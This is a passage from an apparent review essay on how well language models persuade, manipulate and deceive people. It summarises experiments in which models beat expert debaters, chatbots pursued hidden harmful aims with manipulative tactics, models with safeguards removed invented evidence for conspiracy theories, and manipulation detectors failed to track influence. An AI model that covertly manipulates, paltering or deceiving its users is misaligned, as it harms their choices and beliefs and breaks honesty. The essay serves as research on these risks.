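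The researchers looked for strong opponents for the models. They ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed at the same task, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main study. For comparison, they also recruited 132 ordinary members of the public. They recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more per conversation the closer they came to the models' results. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations.

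| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control group moved, and the models moved them about 12.9 points further. The most persuasive of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9.

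In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or a control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but had a larger effect on how much each person gave.

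In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that this result may not carry over to ordinary donations, because people were giving away fractions of a pound. The objection seems fair, since giving up part of a small windfall is a bigger commitment than moving a slider but a much smaller one than setting up a monthly payment.

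### Debaters who studied the winning method

The second experiment comes close to testing whether people can know a strategy without being able to use it. Forty-three of the elite debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the model that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could also see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the model would have written at any point in the conversation.

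The debaters changed how they argued, writing messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims. But their effect on people rose by only 1.0 point, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The models still led them by 4.1 points. Sceptics would call it a knowing-doing gap if a model had studied a method this closely and gained so little.

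The debaters seem to have struggled because they wrote slowly. In the first experiment, they took about 95 seconds per message and wrote 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the models that had to keep messages to about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

The delay was easy to impose, but models that received an instruction to write 51 words tended to write too many or too few. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length each day:

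new length = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, it is asked to write (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42, words per message in the second half. The models therefore matched the debaters' message length on average, though not message by message.

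The estimated difference between the slowed-down models and the coached debaters was zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The models' lead over experts evidently depends on writing a lot very quickly. The tie is still a strong result for the models, because the debaters had by then spent about 16 paid hours preparing subjects they chose themselves, and the models had no such preparation. Both moved people by roughly 9.7 points, about twice as far as ordinary members of the public had in the first experiment, and the number of words they wrote can't explain that difference.

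The set-up also made people slower than they might be at work. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send long messages almost as fast as a model.

### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models win by fitting more information into a conversation. An automated fact-checker found about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the full-speed models and about 12 from the slowed-down ones. People gave the slowed-down models ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 7 points lower for how understood they felt.

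The pattern holds for human persuaders too. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as from 10 to 20). After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between people and models at full speed.

But the number of claims each persuader made wasn't randomly assigned. Slowing the models down changed the delay, the length of their messages and the number of claims at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

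This account also doesn't easily explain the tie with the debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed-down models made about 12 and did no better. Cutting the models from 37 claims to 12, roughly a threefold reduction, reduced their effect by 4.2 points. If claims were all that mattered, the slowed-down models, with more than twice as many as the debaters, should have been 3 or 4 points ahead. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or some of the models' claims added nothing in such short messages.

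It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. Or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. In that case, a model wouldn't need to find out what the listener cares about, because it could mention nearly everything.

The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

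### What instructions and training add

The idea that information persuades came partly from an earlier study by largely the same researchers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average shift in opinion at around 10 points and says conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages, depending on the model.

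The researchers told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, and concentrating on facts and evidence worked best. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this strategy moved people 2.26 points further than a plain instruction to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues report that prompting increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. If the two figures describe the same gain, the plain instruction alone moved people by about 8.4 points, so the models achieved most of the effect without advice on strategy.

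In the later study with experts, human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and attentive listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

Post-training models specifically for persuasion made them as much as 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers got from prompting, larger models or personalisation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg column, gives the example of a GPT-4 model whose accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to include a lot of information.

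Prompting a model to use facts doesn't help every model. Chen and colleagues tested this prompt in August 2025 in an experiment with 12,988 Americans. They measured the share of people who supported a policy after the conversation, so their percentages can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
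| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The numbers are percentage-point increases over a control group, combining one issue about immigration and one about the minimum wage. The plain instruction alone made all four models persuasive. The advice made little difference for three of them and made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

### Candidates and campaign adverts

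People might change their minds more easily about an obscure policy than about a candidate they intend to vote for. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which participants knew they were talking to an AI. Before the 2024 American election, conversations with a model moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About one person in ten in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

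The models mostly persuaded by being polite and giving evidence, and they did far worse when told not to use facts. This fits the policy trials and counts against the common view in political psychology that people ignore facts that conflict with their party loyalties. The smaller effect in the United States suggests that loyalty still matters, although voters there had also had years to make up their minds about Trump.

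Chen and colleagues compared models directly with campaign material. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Conversations with models increased support by 20.3 percentage points, and a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate increased it by 13.5. A conversation takes longer than a video, so the result is little evidence about whether models argue better than people, but it is a sensible comparison for a campaign deciding what to pay for.

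In a second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against whatever view each person had stated. This matters for the sceptic's third premise, that carrying out a strategy requires an effect on people who resist. Someone who reads several hundred words in favour of a policy they disagree with is resisting mildly, and models can overcome that resistance. However, the participants had agreed to take part and had no reason to suspect a trick.

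### Sounding persuasive and arguing well

A model that floods a conversation with claims might persuade people without arguing well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, using PERSUASIO, a debating platform with formal rules. A debater can make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, or concede a point. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

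The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Some systems used one model on its own, and others divided the work among several copies or looked up arguments in a database. The 192 debates were about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. Separately, 3,234 people compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

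Robinson and colleagues turned both sets of results into rankings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each debater *i* a strength *θ*ᵢ and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = e^*θ*ᵢ / (e^*θ*ᵢ + e^*θ*ⱼ)

Two debaters of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater whose strength is 1 point higher than the opponent's has a 73% chance. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so it can rank debaters who never debated each other.

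AI systems took the top nine places for sounding persuasive. In the ranking by debates won, the student who came first was only 15th for sounding persuasive, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). The system that came first for sounding persuasive, which used several copies of GPT-4o and a database, came 13th for debates won.

Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical persuasiveness", but that name overstates what it measures. A model loses only if it judges that it has conceded or withdrawn its own claim, so a stubborn debater with bad arguments could rank very high. Some students also said they weren't familiar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The exact places mean little because there were only 22 debaters and no tests of statistical significance. The two rankings still differ strikingly,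 and someone who wants to manipulate people needs only the ability measured by the first.

Neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind. But together with the finding that people can't easily tell a model's true claims from its false ones, the rankings suggest that weak arguments are not much of an obstacle to persuading people by text.

### Carrying out a strategy and choosing one

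In these trials, ordinary commercial models changed people's minds in back-and-forth political conversations, with a plain instruction and no advice on strategy. For political persuasion, this is strong evidence against the more moderate sceptic's claim that models need something added, such as worked examples or a separate planner, to act on what they know from text.

The trials are weaker evidence about whether a model can plan a conversation around a particular person. In the studies with experts, the researchers had already chosen a strategy that works on most people, prompting models to focus on information or, when asking for donations, on what a gift would achieve. A model could do well by answering each objection with more facts, and much of its lead over experts disappeared when it couldn't include as many facts.

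The models also had little to adapt to. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical participant wrote 68 words in the whole conversation, while the model wrote 614. A good human persuader might have noticed how little the other person was saying and asked a question. Personalisation added little in the largest trial, as one would expect if the models relied on arguments that suit almost everybody.

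Answering an objection requires some adaptation, because the new facts have to address what the person has just said. This may partly explain why conversations are more persuasive than single messages, although conversations also contain many more words. The slowed-down models couldn't rely on long messages but still performed as well as elite debaters, so they must have been doing something else well, plausibly choosing relevant replies.

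There is a further problem with using these results to support Hinton, who expects models to manipulate people because they have read Machiavelli. The winning strategy seems to draw mostly on what models have read about housing, taxes and charities, because those are the facts they put into their messages. Models are plainly using knowledge from text, but it is knowledge of the subject under discussion, not of how to manipulate people. A model might argue very well and still make poor use of what it has read about confidence tricks.

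### The missing effect in elections

If models are this persuasive, their influence should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it after the American midterm elections in November and found almost nothing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on adverts made with AI, about 90% of it by Republican candidates, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by around four points. Tadepalli also points to the influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far influence operations spread, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

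Most of this evidence is not about conversation. The adverts were videos, and NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which Democratic politicians in Greek costume hide inside a Trojan horse. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that such adverts may have failed because they were often absurd. Election results also have many causes, so a four-point polling error is weak evidence about any one of them.

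CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates also used models to text voters, sometimes to change their minds, and that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. These conversations are much closer to the experiments, and the results are discouraging for the campaigns. Tadepalli cites one campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% were still in the conversation an hour or more later.

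Out of 10,000 voters, that makes 170 replies and between 17 and 34 longer conversations. Even if the model moved 34 people by 12.9 points each, the models' average across the three experiments on policy, the average shift over all 10,000 voters would be about 0.04 points, which the campaign would hardly notice.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to read long messages and, he suspects, don't hold their views very strongly. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that persuasion by language models costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but would not transform politics.

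### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The most direct test of these objections is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which appeared on 26 November 2026. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the comparison with campaign adverts, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

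Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny shift compared with how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anybody into an openly persuasive conversation. The finding is good evidence against fears that a chatbot could shift a country's opinions by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Its implications for chatbots' ability to persuade are less clear. The open conversation had a large effect, so the hidden version may have failed mainly because the chatbot had few chances to make its case. Even an excellent persuader would probably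 achieve little with a few remarks about an economic policy while helping someone with a spreadsheet.

On the other hand, using small opportunities to persuade is a skill, and arguably a central one for manipulation, since a confidence trickster can't begin by announcing a 14-minute discussion. Counting how often the subject came up and measuring the effect each time would help to distinguish having few opportunities from using them poorly.

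*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling users beforehand that a chatbot intends to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Campaigns that have to disclose their aims may therefore persuade people less than experiments without a warning suggest, but someone running a fraud would not give the warning.

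### How long a changed mind lasts

Even when a model gets someone's attention, most of its persuasive effect fades. Vanguard reports that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In this follow-up, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies, typically ten months after the original conversation. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

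The 1.9 points that remained make it less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that talks to voters in January can't expect much of the effect to remain in November. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either Claude or the canvassers on how much they donated.

How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political party needs people to hold a view until polling day, whereas a fundraiser, a salesman or a swindler may need agreement for only a few minutes. Repeated conversations might also renew the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

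### Is getting attention part of the skill?

Overall, Linch estimates that current models are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This seems to contradict the results with debaters and canvassers, but Linch uses "persuasion" more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what large groups believe. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, which cover a narrower set of abilities.

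Experiments may understate models' ability to persuade as well as overstate it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile compared with human replies. Researchers in Zurich later used the same model to write comments on the forum itself, without telling its members, and reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. Linch thinks this suggests that ethical rules keep most experiments from showing a model's full ability. The live accounts used methods that an ethics board would normally forbid, such as inventing personal histories. However, the two percentiles measure different things, and members of that forum are already looking for arguments against their views.

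Tadepalli and Simon are right that someone who can't get a hearing can't persuade anybody, so experiments that supply willing listeners leave out a large part of the job. But models may be no worse than people at getting attention, since most voters also ignore texts from human volunteers and shut the door on canvassers. To find out, a campaign could randomly divide its list of voters between a model and experienced human texters, and compare how many people reply, how long they stay, and what they think afterwards. Without that comparison, a response rate of 1.7% may reflect how voters treat campaign texts in general more than how well language models get attention.

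## Manipulative techniques and whether they work

In the political trials, models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Hinton's worry about Machiavelli concerns less honest methods, such as playing on guilt or inventing a deadline. Models can easily write manipulative messages, such as "Everyone else on your street has signed," which puts social pressure on the reader. Researchers need to measure separately whether such a message makes the reader more likely to sign.

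### How often models use manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues took both measurements in studies of Gemini 3 Pro covering public policy, investment and health. The instructed version of the model was given a hidden aim and told to use manipulative techniques, while the aim-only version was given the same aim but told not to deceive anyone.

Another language model then read the replies from the policy conversations and marked any that contained one of the study's eight techniques, which include false promises and turning the participant against another group. The instructed version used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies. The aim-only version, which had not been asked to use any, did so in 8.8%.

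These counts are rough. The model that did the marking labeled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but on borderline cases it matched human labels only 57% of the time. Experts who looked at a few borderline cases agreed with its labels only slightly more often than chance.

Researchers can count techniques cheaply across many models because doing so doesn't require human participants. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 everyday scenarios, such as choosing what to buy or asking for emotional support. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 techniques, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, while GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower. Flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations.

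A benchmark like this can also show how a prompt changes what a model writes. DeepSeek-V3.2 used more emotional blackmail when prompted to steer the user towards a particular outcome, and less when prompted to respect the user's autonomy.

Simulated users can distort even the counts. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the instructed version and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the aim-only version. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently. A high score in *CogManip* may partly reflect intentions that never reached the user, because GPT-4o also read the tested model's private reasoning.

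### What people believed and did

The DeepMind studies also measured what people believed and did. In the investment studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to a model that favoured one of them, and then divided the money again. They could keep a small bonus ($1 in the American version) or stake it on their plan, which they believed might double or halve it. In the health studies, participants compared two invented supplements and could give up part of their payment for a trial supply.

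The table shows the share of people who switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, among those who began on the other side. It also shows the share who put up money.

| Outcome | Instructed version | Aim-only version | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
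| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy and investment, both versions of the model changed many more minds than the cards did. They had less effect on what people did with their money, and only the difference in investment was statistically significant. Even that result is hard to interpret, because participants staked the bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, so staking it may show confidence more than agreement with the model. About 40% of the people who had talked to either version signed a petition, which cost nothing, compared with 34% of those who had read cards.

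Results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act, although fewer of them strengthened the view they already held. But these comparisons combine people who talked to a model with people who read cards, so they show differences in how people responded to the experiment as a whole, and not necessarily in how well the model manipulated them.

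### Whether more techniques have more effect

In the policy studies, the instructed version used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the aim-only version, but the difference in how many people changed their minds could have been due to chance. The investment studies had similar results, except that the instructed version more often strengthened a preference people already had (49% compared with 42%).

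In health, by contrast, the instructed version persuaded 55% of people to switch supplements, while the aim-only version persuaded 41%, which was no better than the cards. The instruction evidently helped, but perhaps not because the techniques themselves were effective. Participants found the model repetitive and poorly informed about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety restrictions made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. People rated the instructed version's knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 and the aim-only version's at 2.8, so the instruction may have worked partly by making the conversation less dull.

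Akbulut and colleagues also found that, in the policy conversations, people changed their minds more often when the model turned them against another group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them, and less often when it appealed to fear or guilt. No technique was clearly linked to signing or donating.

It would be a mistake to conclude that appeals to fear backfire, since a model may turn to fear only when its other arguments are failing. Suppose an appeal to fear makes everyone 10 percentage points easier to persuade, but the model uses it mostly on stubborn people:

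| | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people | 30 of 50 persuaded (60%) | 7 of 10 persuaded (70%) |
| Stubborn people | 2 of 10 persuaded (20%) | 9 of 30 persuaded (30%) |
| Everyone | 32 of 60 persuaded (53%) | 16 of 40 persuaded (40%) |

Appeals to fear help with both kinds of people, yet they appear to do harm overall. To measure their real effect, researchers would have to choose at random which participants hear one.

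Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations closer to everyday use, in a project called PUPPET. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States choose an ordinary question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden aim and a random selection of manipulative techniques to use. The aim was either harmful, such as encouraging risky investments, or meant to benefit the user. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

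The odds that people moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful aim as when it had a beneficial one. Models used the same techniques with both aims, so the difference came from the aim. A model with a beneficial aim had no reason to push people towards the harmful belief, so this result doesn't mean that harmful aims are more persuasive in general.

Shen and colleagues then ran several existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. Eight of the nine measures had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models predicting each person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the predicted and actual change. But they had each person's first rating, which helps because someone who starts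 at 95 can hardly move up.

This is good evidence against using such detectors to judge how much a conversation has influenced someone. It is weaker evidence that the techniques have no effect, because a detector that identifies them badly would also show no correlation. Even two trained people agreed only 55% of the time on which technique a reply used.

In *CogManip*, by contrast, the higher a model's manipulation score, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. The study's design helps to explain why this is so close to −1, the strongest possible value. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversation, so its character may have given in to the same replies that it recognised as manipulative. Yue and colleagues also correlated 65 averages, each covering 200 conversations, which hides most of the variation between individual conversations. They acknowledge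 that simulated users may not resist in the complex ways that people do. Their benchmark can show that a model writes guilt trips under a certain prompt, but testing whether those guilt trips work requires experiments with people.

To decide what to test for, developers need to know whether manipulative techniques work. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a threshold that Google DeepMind recently added to its safety framework on an exploratory basis. It concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold depends on a model's effect on people, not on how many techniques it uses, which makes sense given the results so far. But severe harm is far beyond anything researchers can ethically produce in an experiment, and King cautions that laboratory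 results don't necessarily predict what happens outside the laboratory.

### Adding a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a written list of techniques helps a model manipulate people. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as buying a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

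Some participants talked to a neutral assistant. Others talked to one that secretly tried to steer them to a particular harmful option. Its prompt awarded it 100 points if they chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group talked to an assistant with the same secret aim and a list of 11 tactics from research on manipulation, with descriptions and examples. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from another harmful option.

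| Type of choice | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim had a large effect. The list had almost none, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one. With about 114 financial choices in each group, the list's true effect could plausibly range from a 14-point reduction to an 11-point increase. That range is too narrow, because each person made three choices, which are unlikely to be independent.

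The list may also have made the assistant's motives more obvious. In comments on the financial conversations, 28.9% of people who had talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked to the assistant with only the aim. With only 38 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it if textbook tactics are easy to recognise.

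Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation by AI doesn't require sophisticated tactics. That goes a little too far, because even the assistant without the list of tactics had a profile of each participant's personality, and its prompt told it to work out what the participant believed and wanted, and to consider their weaknesses, before each reply. The result shows that the list adds little when an assistant already has this help, but it doesn't show that a manipulative aim is enough by itself.

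### Permission to lie

The evidence is clearer for deception than for any of the other techniques. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

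The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points, respectively). People were apparently no harder to mislead than to correct, at least when they started out undecided.

The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If *x* is the average effect in the remaining 85.2%, then

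0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

so *x* is about 7.8 points. A model that mostly kept to the truth therefore retained about two-thirds of the effect of one that could lie freely. It managed this by *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out the context that makes a suspicious fact innocent.

Lying seems to have contributed about 4 of the ordinary model's 11.9 points. This is a rough estimate because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment instead of randomly assigning them to a truthful or a lying model.

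More lying did not always mean more persuasion. The last experiment used four newer models with permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the researchers told them to promote a theory:

| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

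Among the three models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the conspiracy theory the most. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory. That is reassuring about its safeguards, but gives little evidence about how well it could promote a conspiracy theory if someone removed them.

The effects on behaviour were again weaker than the effects on belief. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory rose by at most about 9 percentage points after a model argued for it, and fell by 24 points after a model argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. The models' success was also easy to reverse.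 In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

### Whether knowledge of techniques does the work

A list of tactics made no detectable difference in the study by Sabour and colleagues, and instructions to use manipulative techniques made little difference in the DeepMind studies of policy and investment. The techniques may have little effect, or the models may not have needed the list because they had already learned the tactics. Every version was pretrained on the same books, so the comparisons test only whether a reminder helps. They don't show whether a model could do as well without having learned the tactics at all.

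The DeepMind counts help to decide between these explanations. If techniques appear at random in a model's replies, a conversation with five replies has a 37% chance of containing at least one technique from the aim-only version (1 − 0.912^5) and an 84% chance from the instructed version (1 − 0.697^5). In the policy studies, the aim-only version made people switch sides 14 percentage points more often than the cards did. If techniques had caused all of that difference, the instructed version's advantage over the cards should have been more than twice as large, at about 32 points, but it was 18. The techniques might have replaced better arguments in the instructed version, but it seems more likely that most of the effect came from something other than the techniques.

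In financial conversations, Sabour and colleagues' assistant, which chose its tactics from a list, mostly made the harmful option sound enjoyable, drew attention away from its drawbacks, or presented them as advantages. It rarely used false urgency or tried to make people doubt their own judgement. Sales assistants use the milder methods every day without having names for them, and a model can learn them from the many adverts and sales pitches in its training text. DeepMind's eight techniques don't include these methods, so the aim-only version may have used them often without being counted as doing so.

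The models therefore seem to have relied less on knowledge of named techniques than on having an aim to pursue, facts or made-up claims about the subject, and probably ordinary salesmanship. Hinton may be right that models learn to manipulate people from text, but they may have learned more from adverts than from writers on manipulation such as Machiavelli.

These results give the sceptics only limited support. Being able to describe manipulative techniques may make little difference to models in short conversations like these, but the models still led many people to worse choices and false beliefs. The experiments also don't test the strongest sceptical claim, that textual knowledge makes no difference to what a model can do. To test it, researchers would have to compare an ordinary model with a copy trained without any writing about manipulation. If the copy persuaded just as many people,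 the sceptics would be right about that kind of writing.

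## Keeping up a deception against someone who looks for it

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model had to keep up a false story for only one short conversation, with a listener who had no particular reason to expect lies. A confidence trick can last for weeks, and the victim may start checking. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses the term *sustained deception* for a series of signals that keeps someone's beliefs away from the truth in a way that benefits the sender. According to the survey, a system needs to be able to perceive its situation, plan, and carry the deception out. Sceptics think a model can't get some of these abilities from reading.

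### What a lasting lie requires

Researchers often study sustained deception with hidden-role games such as Werewolf, also known as Mafia. Most players are villagers, and a few are secretly werewolves, who know one another. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, a villager called the seer learns another player's role, and a villager called the doctor protects someone. Each day the survivors talk and vote to exile one player, and everyone then learns that player's role. The villagers win if they exile all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

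Suppose Anna and Ben are the werewolves. On the second day, the others are about to exile Ben. Anna says, "I'm the seer. I checked Ben on the first night, and he's a villager." Carla, the real seer, asks why Anna voted to exile Ben the day before. "If I'd defended him, the werewolves would have guessed who I was and killed me," Anna replies. "I'm only telling you now because you're about to exile him."

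Anna's story has to fit everything she has already done in public. She voted against Ben on the first day to hide their alliance, and that deception now makes the new one harder to keep up.

Anna also has to keep track of what each listener knows. Ben knows that she is lying and will play along. Carla knows too, because she is the only seer, but she can't prove it. The other players know only how everyone voted. Before Anna spoke, she didn't know who the seer was, so she had to be ready for almost anyone at the table to contradict her.

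Anna's lie may save her partner, Ben, on the second day, whereas on the first day it would have invited a challenge and gained her very little. It is still risky, because if the others exile Ben anyway, they will see his role and know what Anna is.

Finally, she has to repair the story when Carla challenges it. Everyone saw the vote, so she can't credibly deny it, and she gives it an innocent explanation that nobody can check. But her answer creates a new problem, because the werewolves would normally kill a seer who had revealed herself. If Anna is still alive the next morning, somebody will ask why.

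### Cicero and its planner

Programs played hidden-role games before language models existed, but they communicated through rigid protocols instead of ordinary language (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *CaM-Wolf*). Meta's Cicero (2022) could negotiate in English. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. Players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so nothing forces them to keep their promises.

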